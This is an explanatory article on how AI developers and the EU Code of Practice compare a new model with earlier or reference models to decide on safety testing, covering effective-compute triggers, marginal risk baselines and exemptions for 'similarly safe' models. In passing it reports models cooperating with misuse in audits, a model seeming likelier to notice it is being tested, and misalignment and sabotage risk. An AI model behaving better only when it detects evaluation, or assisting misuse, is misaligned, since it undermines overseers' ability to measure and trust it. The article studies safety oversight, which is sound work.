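# Judging a new AI model against earlier or existing models

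## What it means to compare a new model with another one

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. The fullest tests are slow. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, suggests at least 20 business days for most of them. Major developers now release several models a year, many of them modest updates. Safety rules therefore often depend on how a new model compares with another one. The comparison can lead to more testing, less testing, or a report to the authorities.

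In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had to decide how much to test Claude Opus 4.1, an update of Claude Opus 4, which had gone through a full set of safety tests about three months earlier. Anthropic could repeat all of those tests, run a lighter set, or only report what had changed. Its policy at the time required the full set only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one to have undergone it. A model met that description if its gains on automated tests in risky domains equaled at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute expresses better performance as a multiple of the computing power used in training. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy required no new tests. Anthropic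 voluntarily ran lighter automated tests and published the results.

### Thresholds and triggers

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do in a domain where ability could become dangerous, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. They range from automated question sets to uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are fixed levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards regardless of what other models can do. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and security against theft of the model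 itself.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes this arrangement as an "if-then" structure in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). If a model reaches the ability, the developer must add protections. This is appealing because nobody has to pay for safeguards against abilities that no model yet has. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve company policies, found capability thresholds in nine of them.

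A model's score depends partly on how hard testers work to draw out its full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time. This work is called elicitation. The European Commission asks developers to be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, since a weaker test would underestimate what those people could get it to do.

A trigger is a condition that, once met, requires an action such as testing, reporting or notification. Triggers can be based on a capability threshold, a date or an amount of training compute. They can also be based on the size of the step, meaning the difference in capability between a new model and its reference model, the model it is compared with. A step always involves two models, while a threshold applies to the new model alone, although some thresholds also include a comparison. For example, OpenAI sets one of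 its biological thresholds at meaningful help to novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, with nothing subtracted. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds over a stated baseline, and the baseline is the state of affairs with which one compares the model: another model, a set of models, or a world without modern AI. Written out:

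marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under the baseline

The formula can't be applied until someone specifies its last term, the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 in a world with only the technology of 2023. It rises to 4 in 1,000 once a developer's previous model is in use, to 6 in 1,000 after a competitor releases a stronger one, and to 6.5 in 1,000 when the developer adds its new model. The marginal risk of the new model is then 5.5 in 1,000 against the world of 2023, 2.5 in 1,000 against the world just after the developer's previous release, and 0.5 in 1,000 against the world just before the new release. All three figures are correct, so a developer that reports one without naming the baseline tells readers very little. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of company safety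 policies, found developers inconsistent on this point. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" in a narrower sense than the formula, to mean an argument that its own systems look less risky given the risks that other AI systems pose anyway.

Why would anyone settle for the difference, when the total is what finally matters? Mostly because the total is so hard to get. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little evidence from which to calculate a probability. A comparison can still be informative when the probabilities themselves are unknown. If a test misjudges two models by the same amount *e*, the error drops out of the subtraction:

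(new model's ability + *e*) − (reference model's ability + *e*) = new model's ability − reference model's ability

In its voluntary tests of Opus 4.1, for example, Anthropic had an automated auditor put Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and a third model through simulated conversations, 1,160 with each model, based on 290 scenarios. Many of the scenarios were extreme; in some, the auditor sought help with acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI grader then scored the transcripts for bad behaviour. The scores depended heavily on which scenarios the auditor ran, so they couldn't show how often a model would help a real criminal, and Anthropic warned readers not to rely on them in absolute terms. It did treat the differences between models as interpretable. The clearest was a drop of about 25 percent, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, in how often the model cooperated with egregious misuse.

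The same reasoning applies beyond frontier models. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) consider an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system. To score either one, the organisation would need the right answers, which it often lacks because outcomes arrive years late, cost too much to establish or never become known. Their framework instead estimates the difference between the two, which is more practical.

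Comparing two models cancels only the errors that both share. Opus 4.1, for example, seemed slightly more likely than Opus 4 to suspect that it was being tested. Even a small difference of this kind can distort a comparison, because if a newer model behaves better when it recognises a test, part of the measured improvement comes from that recognition. A step also differs from a marginal risk. A step is a difference in ability, whereas risk also depends on the safeguards around the model, how many people use it and what they want from it. A more able model with much better safeguards may add less risk than its reference model did.

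A harder objection is that a small difference doesn't show whether the total risk is tolerable. The discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains an example with three developers, each independently 80 percent likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Without one of the developers, it is still 96 percent. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total, although any one of them alone would probably cause a catastrophe. The numbers are deliberately absurd, but the arithmetic is sound, and each developer's marginal risk shrinks further as the others become more dangerous. Anthropic partly concedes the point in its 2026 policy, where it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution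 is limited.

### Alarm and exemption

One use of comparisons in rules is to trigger scrutiny that would not otherwise happen. A large gain in capability can require more tests, a published analysis or a restricted release. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose most serious risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic also decided in 2026 not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities", and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

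A comparison can exempt a new model from scrutiny that would otherwise apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company may skip laborious investigations, such as uplift trials, for some models that do not push the frontier of capability, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. The EU Code also has an exemption for models that resemble one already accepted as safe.

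If testers elicit the new model poorly, they can underestimate the step from the reference model to the new one. They then fail to raise an alarm when they should, or grant the developer an exemption it shouldn't get. If they overestimate the step, they raise a false alarm or deny the developer an exemption it deserved. For safety, underestimating the step is the dangerous error in both uses. A developer can also underestimate the step by overrating the reference model, and Williams and colleagues worry about companies that overestimate a competitor's model and then relax their own protections.

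The two uses differ most when nobody has a good measurement. An alarm adds scrutiny only if there is evidence of a large step, so a poorly measured model gets no extra scrutiny, whereas an exemption requires evidence of a small step, so the same model still faces the full tests. Better measurement can therefore save a developer weeks of testing under an exemption, but can only add testing under an alarm. Many rules look like both. Anthropic's old rule, for example, required full testing for "notably more capable" models and did not require it for others. Such rules should be classified by what happens when the evidence is poor, and a rule that requires tests only once someone has shown a large step is an alarm in that respect.

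Ability also has many dimensions, so saying that a new model is "no step" beyond an older one is a stronger claim than it sounds. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and it issued no new Risk Report, its periodic account of the dangers from all its models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the earlier verdict could carry over only if Opus 4.8 were no more capable than Mythos Preview on any relevant axis. Opus 4.8 had scored higher on two evaluations of chemical and biological risk, one on evading the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and the other on predictions about RNA. Anthropic discounted both results. The critic's logic is right, but the exemption was only partial. Anthropic still tested Opus 4.8 for weapons-related abilities, automated research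 and misalignment, and the critic's two exceptions come from those tests.

### Four comparison points

Whether a new model counts as a large advance or none at all can depend on which model it is compared with. Anthropic found Opus 5 substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 across the board, but judged it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the strongest model Anthropic offered for general use. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 but worse than Claude Mythos 5.

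A new model can be compared with four main baselines. The most readily available is the developer's own previous model, either the last one it released or the last one it fully assessed, which may be different models. A regulator may prefer a model that has already been fully assessed and found acceptable, so that the new model's assessment can rely on the earlier verdict. Others use competitors' released models, reasoning that a new model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. The fourth baseline is a fixed earlier state of the world, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's threshold or the best AI models of 2023, which Anthropic gives as an example in defining one of its weapons thresholds.

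These views differ on how large an advance should count. A rule that compares each model with its predecessor is usually triggered by a large jump, not by ordinary progress. A rule that lets a new model rely on another model's safety assessment must set a much lower limit, because even a modest gain may take the new model beyond what the assessors accepted. The views also differ on baseline drift, the build-up of risk when each model is compared with a recent one and each step looks small. A fixed baseline shows the total change, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it could handicap a developer whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The comparisons also require very different measurements. A developer can run any test it likes on its own last model, but it knows a competitor's model mostly through public access and published scores, and it has to reconstruct a fixed baseline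 such as the world of 2023.

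## Comparing with the developer's own previous model

A developer knows its own earlier model better than it knows anyone else's. It has the weights of both models, so it can test them on the same questions with the same tools, computing time and grader. It can also test versions that outsiders never see. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may not show its full abilities, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for tests on models without safety training and for at least enough fine-tuning to reduce refusals. A regulator with ordinary access to the product can do neither. The developer can also track a new model's progress during training.

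Full assessments are expensive, and comparing a new model with its predecessor can help developers reserve them for the models that need them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes one exercise from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026. Teams with access to the model worked on two scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each, and graders marked their reports. Suppose a predecessor fell well short of every danger level in exercises like this, and quick automated tests show that the new model is only slightly better. Another exercise of the same size will most likely lead to the same verdict, and the experts could instead spend their time on a model that differs substantially or on improving the tests.

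This reasoning assumes that ability grows smoothly, so that a small gain on the quick tests means a small gain on the slow ones. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it admitted to relying on observation and rough predictions about how far its models were from danger. It thought the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a sudden change in capabilities or propensities with scale among the limitations of its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Yet the same argument also claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That claim is reasonable as long as the new models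 resemble the old ones in the ways that matter, which the assessment is partly meant to establish.

### Fourfold steps and calendar months

In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to evaluating its models each time effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It also wanted a sixfold buffer, so that the tests should give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Because the next test came after a fourfold increase, a model that passed would still be short of the dangerous level at that test by at least a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). This margin mattered because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place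 before reaching the next level.

Effective compute needs a more exact definition here. In Anthropic's 2025 policy, an increase of K means that a pretrained model performs as much better on the relevant tasks as the baseline model would have done with K times its training compute. Let P(C) be the score that the older training method reaches with an amount of compute C, and let C₀ be the amount the older model actually used. If the new model scores *s*, one looks for the amount C* at which the old method would have reached that score:

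P(C*) = *s*, and K = C* / C₀

The new model doesn't need to have used C*, because both better algorithms and more hardware count. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency gives a ninefold "effective scaleup".

The formula looks more exact than the measurement behind it. Usually nobody has trained the old method with C*, so C* is estimated by extending a trend line. The estimate also depends on which tasks are used, since a model may have made a fourfold gain in coding and a much smaller one in biology. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, but it called the choice of method an open research question and reserved the right to replace the metric. The definition covers pretrained models, so it leaves out any gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools.

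In October 2024, Anthropic changed its testing schedule into a comparison based on whether a model was "notably more capable", which it later used to exempt Claude Opus 4.1 from the full tests. A preliminary assessment would check whether the model had gained 4x in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation gains, since the last comprehensive assessment. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no metric for such gains. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment even when a model met neither condition.

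Anthropic moved from three months to six because it thought the shorter interval made its teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It had some evidence for this from its latest evaluations, which it disclosed finishing three days after the three-month deadline. It thought the delay had improved them because the teams used the time to refine their elicitation. Some evaluations still lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post on the change, similarly argues that testing before each release is costly, delays the release and gives companies an incentive to rush. These points support a longer interval but not six months in particular, and Anthropic didn't argue for six over four or five.

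Anthropic's new policy promised to test its models "routinely" to see whether they were still far enough below the thresholds. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, found that wording too loose and preferred a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The fourfold condition can trigger an assessment only if someone measures the model, and "routinely" sets no schedule for doing so. A model could pass the fourfold mark in March and go unmeasured until August. The policy did add that the full testing should "ideally" finish within about a month of the model's reaching the standard, but that is not a firm deadline. The objection has less force against the six-month condition, because the date of the last comprehensive assessment determines when the next one is due.

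In the same revision, Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer, a less visible change that may have mattered more. It explained that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how much room a model needed, and asked instead for informal forecasts of how test results would change before the next round. That seems an honest account of the science. But a fourfold interval is safe only if the last full assessment showed that the model was more than a fourfold increase away from a threshold, and after October 2024 nothing in the rule guaranteed that. Anthropic evidently saw this gap, since a footnote let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step when a model came out just below a threshold.

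The 2025 policy used the same metric for a much stricter comparison. If a model needed Anthropic's next level of security and that security wasn't ready, Anthropic would not train another model of comparable or greater ability, defined as at least 1x the first model's effective compute. Anthropic would monitor the new model during pretraining and pause if the model reached the old one's level.

### "Significantly more capable"

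Anthropic had begun to move away from the fourfold rule before it rewrote the policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by each future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that it could no longer confidently rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research without making judgments more subjective than it liked. So it stopped relying on the threshold alone and wrote the reports anyway, starting with Claude Opus 4.6. Because the comparison point is fixed at Opus 4.5, a series of small improvements would eventually clearly exceed it.

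Two weeks later the rewritten policy replaced the preliminary and comprehensive assessments with Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report covers every model that Anthropic offers publicly on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any model used inside the company that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. Comparisons with earlier models matter mostly between reports, when either of two events requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of a single model.

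One condition is the public deployment of a "significantly more capable" model, where the analyses that count are those of chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research. The other concerns models that only Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic must publish an analysis of such a model within 30 days of determining that it could pose risks of misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all models already analysed. Unlike the condition for public models, this one depends on risk rather than capability, so an internal model no more capable than its predecessor could meet it if Anthropic gave it far more freedom to act. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes its determination, and the rule sets no deadline for that, so the earlier complaint about "routinely" applies here too.

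In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview significantly more capable than any prior model and published a separate report on its risks. The model's system card also has a section on how it changes the analysis in the latest Risk Report, from February. Without these, the public would have had only the February report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that its claims covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. An analysis that describes only what has changed since an earlier one also inherits the earlier one's weaknesses, and the February report had some. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it cited a staff survey that the reviewers thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

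A fixed schedule would have been too slow for Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on LessWrong, takes the model's scores from Anthropic's graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scored about 153, and Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored about 161. A gain of 8 points had previously taken roughly six months. The old policy's six-month condition measures time rather than progress, so it would not have been triggered, and only the fourfold condition could have applied.

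Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" is harder to classify. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains without meaning to release, but that staff were already using it heavily for coding and agentic work. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's assessment that Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, about a month of progress. However, it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for Mythos Preview.

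Model 2 is hardly "significantly" more capable by the index, but there is a decent case that it is by the research test, which bears directly on one of the two risks that the rule for internal models covers. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work and gave it fewer general skills. The comparison with Mythos Preview doesn't settle the matter either, because that jump was exceptionally large, and a model could fall well short of it and still be significantly more capable than anything before. Anthropic did cover Model 2 in its August report, so the public got an analysis. If Anthropic had decided not to, the rule would have given an outsider very little basis for judging that decision.

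Under the fourfold rule, an outsider could have asked for K and checked whether it was above four. Now the condition depends on Anthropic's own judgment. Mowshowitz calls its judgments about new models "a function of vibes": the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a little, and then it decides. He thinks the decisions are usually good and agrees with the one on biological weapons for Mythos 5.2, but he would like to know how high the numbers would have had to be to change it. More broadly, he expects companies to adjust or get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and he thinks they should need much better reasons to change a rule when a model is about to meet it.

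This loss is easy to exaggerate. Only Anthropic could calculate K, using a method it considered unfinished, and outsiders would have had to take the figure on trust. The company could also always revise the policy, as Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky stresses in his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But the number did set a threshold before anyone knew which model would cross it. Even a somewhat arbitrary threshold has some value, because a company under pressure to release a model has less room to interpret "four" than "significantly".

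The 2026 rule still has advantages. It covers risks from models that never reach the public, and it requires a publication where the old rule required a test. It also requires Anthropic to reassess risk at regular intervals, even if no model has become much more capable. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Because no jump in ability was involved, a rule that responded only to such jumps would have given Anthropic no reason to revisit its estimate.

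### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have also dropped their numerical thresholds. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) promised evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three companies thus set thresholds of two, four and six times effective compute, which suggests that none of them had much evidence for its figure.

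OpenAI's framework of April 2025 instead covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a safeguards report. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including important ones used only inside the company. It also includes incremental updates and distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, if their capabilities have risen significantly and unexpectedly.

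The word "unexpectedly" is a little awkward. An update with a large but expected gain isn't on that part of the list, although the general rule would still cover it if it might reach a new threshold. OpenAI can also only find an unexpected gain by testing, so the rule makes sense only if every update gets at least some quick automated tests. The framework provides for such tests, alongside slower and deeper studies.

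The framework also covers a case that a comparison between two models misses. If OpenAI lets customers fine-tune an existing model, or releases its weights, the model's earlier assessment may no longer apply. The risk may have grown a great deal even though it is the same model, with no increase in capability.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework treats new models and new versions differently. A new frontier model gets a risk assessment before its first external deployment. A later version gets another if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, until Google DeepMind retires the model or deploys a more capable one. The distinction is convenient, but it makes the need for an assessment depend partly on what the company calls a new model. An update that would have to meet these conditions as a new version might get a full assessment automatically if it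 were released under a new name.

### Last assessed or last released

All these rules compare a new model with one the developer already has, and it matters a great deal whether that is the last model it released or the last one it fully assessed. The two are the same when releases are rare and each gets a full assessment, but they differ once small updates follow one another quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that pair on 9 June 2026. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed 84 days later, on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, 69 days after that.

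Suppose, with invented figures, that each update in such a series adds a factor of 1.5 in effective compute, and that a full assessment is due at 4x. Compared with the last release, every update is a step of 1.5 and none of them ever needs a full assessment. After ten updates the newest model is nearly 58 times ahead of the one that assessors last examined thoroughly. Compared with the last fully assessed model, the steps add up:

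1.5 → 2.25 → 3.4 → 5.1

The fourth update passes 4x and gets the comprehensive assessment, and the count starts again from there. The six-month limit also runs from the last comprehensive assessment. With releases every ten or twelve weeks, a limit that ran from the previous release would never be reached. If Mythos 5 had been the last model to get a comprehensive assessment under the old policy, the six months would have run out on 9 December 2026, no matter how many updates had shipped in between.

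Gains are also easier to detect against the older model. A 1.5x gain may be lost in the ordinary variation between test runs, so a developer can truthfully report no significant difference ten times in a row. A fivefold gain is much harder to overlook. However, using the older model requires more frequent full assessments, some of which will find nothing new, and the developer has to keep that model able to run the tests.

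From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's policy compared a new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so light tests on an update, like those on Opus 4.1, did not move the comparison point. The current policy is less strict. It compares a new model with all models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, and it expressly counts an analysis in a system card. Anthropic publishes a system card discussing these risks with each major release. Each update can therefore become part of the comparison for the next one, and in a series of small steps no single model need ever be "significantly more capable" than all the earlier ones. The results for Mythos 5.2 show what one such step might look like. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz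 considers the results as a whole a modest improvement and agrees that this model probably crossed no line, but he doubts that the method will give warning before a later model does.

Google DeepMind's wording does not specify whether a "material increase" is measured from the last version assessed or the last version shipped. OpenAI's main condition avoids this ambiguity in principle because it compares a model with a threshold rather than a predecessor. But OpenAI's separate provision for incremental updates has the same ambiguity, since an increase can only be unexpected relative to some earlier model, and the framework does not specify which one.

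Under Anthropic's current rule, the Risk Report issued every three to six months has to cover gains too small to meet the off-cycle condition. The report includes all publicly deployed models, so small gains can go without a full analysis for about half a year at most. How much they can add up to in that time depends on the pace of progress. In early 2026, a jump that used to take six months took two.

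## Comparing with a model already accepted as safe

A comparison with a predecessor shows how far a developer has moved since an earlier model. It doesn't show that the earlier model was safe. A stricter view therefore takes as its reference a model whose risks someone has already assessed in full and found acceptable. If the new model is no more dangerous, it should get the same verdict, and the developer can rely on the old assessment instead of repeating it:

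risk of the new model ≤ risk of the reference model ≤ acceptable risk

The old assessment has shown that the reference model's risk is acceptable, so the developer only has to show that the new model's risk is no higher, which is usually much easier. But the old finding must still be true. If people have since learned to get around the reference model's safeguards, showing that the new model is no riskier doesn't establish that its risk is acceptable.

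The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes two ways to make this comparison. A developer can show that the new model is broadly less capable than one that was safe even without safeguards. Or the developer can show that the new model is about as capable as one that was safe with particular safeguards, provided the new model has similar safeguards. The Forum expects such a comparison to be enough for most models behind the frontier. Developers can then reserve slower studies, such as uplift trials, for models that might be more capable than any assessed before.

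This could save a lot of work. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In July 2025, the chairs appointed by the European Commission to draft the Code's safety chapter cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that mark within a few years. Many will be well behind the best models of their day.

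METR uses the same idea outside the Code, in a template for companies that trail the frontier. Such a company treats its models as safe to develop and deploy, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, as long as their general abilities are below those of, for example, the frontier models of early 2024. The company's models must also score substantially lower than those frontier models and human experts on low-cost tests of dangerous abilities. When a model no longer meets these conditions, the company starts more thorough evaluations.

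A lower score doesn't always mean a lower risk, though. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model can gain a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer, and still score lower on traditional benchmarks. A new kind of input or output that helps people with biology lab work could warrant a thorough assessment even if the model's general scores are below the frontier. Any rule that lets developers skip tests based on a comparison has to account for new abilities that general scores can miss.

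### Which models can serve as a reference

Appendix 2 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the most detailed rules of this kind. A safe reference model is one whose risk a developer may treat as acceptable. A similarly safe or safer model is a new model that resembles a safe reference model closely enough to exempt its developer from some of the Code's duties. Both labels apply to one systemic risk at a time. Developers that have signed the Code must always consider at least four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (which the Code treats as a single risk), large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

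To qualify as a safe reference model, a model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have completed the Code's full process. In that process, the developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer adds protections and starts again. The process also requires that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, has received the developer's Model Report.

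The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report first. Developers also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, although the Code requires them to justify those criteria and include a safety margin. So in practice, a model "accepted as safe" is usually one its own developer has accepted.

The developer of the new model must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, including its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this visibility for the developer's own models and for any model on which the developer has all the information it would need to carry out the full process itself, including the weights. Few companies will have that much information about a competitor's closed model. Downloadable weights may not be enough either, since evaluators may also need to know about the training data. A developer could still argue that it knows enough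 about some other model, but the Code would then require it to allow for whatever it doesn't know.

Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which turns the Code into a procedure for an imaginary company, mentions incident reports and monitoring after release as possible sources of such grounds.

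### Models older than the Code

The rule on older models is the weakest part of this test. A model that reached the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference although nobody has assessed it under the Code. The models old enough for this rule include OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs named on the day of publication as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. They also include GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which CSET's *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025) puts in the systemic-risk class.

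This rule admits older models for a practical reason. The process was new when the chapter came out and no model had completed it, so without the rule there would have been no reference models. Older models also have a record of public use, but that record is weak evidence about catastrophes because they are rare. Having no grounds for concern about a model also doesn't establish that its risks are acceptable.

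The AI Act's timetable widens the gap. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Until then, developers can justify a new model as safe by comparing it with an older one that the Act hasn't yet obliged anyone to assess.

Comparing only the models' abilities can also mislead a developer. As a precaution, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections suited to a model that might have reached a threshold for biological risk. Its risk may well be acceptable with those protections, but a developer that looked only at abilities could conclude that an equally able model without them was equally safe. The Code guards against this by including safeguards in the comparison.

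The cut-off date has the advantage of being fixed, so no model released since then can join the group without completing the full process. As frontier models improve, the old models become less useful as references for the strongest new ones, and the rule matters mainly for models behind the frontier.

### What the new model must show

A new model has to match the reference model in its risk scenarios, its test scores and its other known characteristics.

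A risk scenario describes how harm might come about. The developer must carry out the Code's risk identification for the new model and foresee no scenario materially different from those for the reference model. Suppose the reference model can explain how a type of cyberattack works, while the new one can find a target and carry out the attack. Both pose a risk of cyberattacks, but the scenarios are materially different.

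The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant, light-weight benchmark, beyond "a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. This condition is far stricter than Anthropic's old fourfold rule.

The Code then loosens the condition by letting developers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. This is sensible, because a model that is slightly better at general science questions may be no more useful to a poisoner. But it means developers must judge risk instead of only comparing scores, and the light tests were supposed to make that judgment unnecessary. The Code does not define "negligible" or "minor", and deciding whether a score is really no higher also requires statistical analysis.

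The European Commission's chapter also leaves open which benchmarks are relevant, though a web version with slightly different wording refers to benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. A cautious developer would use both anyway. The Frontier Model Forum mentions LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, as a specialised test, but notes that general knowledge tests may capture jumps in capability that specialised ones miss. It also recommends tests that can separate weaker models from stronger ones. If the reference model already answers nearly every question correctly, a far more capable model can hardly score higher, so it would pass the comparison.

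The last condition covers what the benchmarks don't measure. There must be no known difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies, safeguards or access to tools that the developer could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher. A model with identical scores but a weaker filter would fail, and so would one with a new and dangerous way to interact with laboratory equipment. The first part covers only known differences, but the Code separately requires open-ended testing of every model to find unexpected behaviour, so a developer that does this properly can't remain ignorant of such differences for long.

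The developer must also choose which versions to compare. One model can exist in several versions, with different tools and safeguards. The Code's glossary specifies that a comparison between models refers to a single version of each, but not which versions to pair. If a developer tested a new version that refuses most dangerous questions against an old one without safety training, the new model would look less capable than it is. A fair test of ability needs versions with equally few safeguards, and the developer can then compare the safeguards separately.

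On top of all this, the developer must add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. The Code has no formula for the margin. For the benchmark scores, one natural way to apply it is this:

new model's score + safety margin ≤ reference model's score + negligible error

A wider margin requires the new model to fall further below the reference. A developer can justify a thin margin if it is comparing two of its own models on tests it has repeated many times, but it needs a wide one if it relies on another company's model without fully knowing how that company trained it. This is a good feature of the rule, because the exemption is harder to get when the developer knows less.

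### What the status relieves

A developer whose model passes is free of several duties, though they don't all depend on the same number of risks.

| Duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outside experts before release | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer |
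| An updated Model Report at least every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Only if the model is similarly safe or safer on every identified risk |
| A public summary of the Model Report | If the model is similarly safe or safer; the Code does not specify on how many risks |
| A public summary of the developer's safety framework | Only if all of the developer's models are similarly safe or safer |

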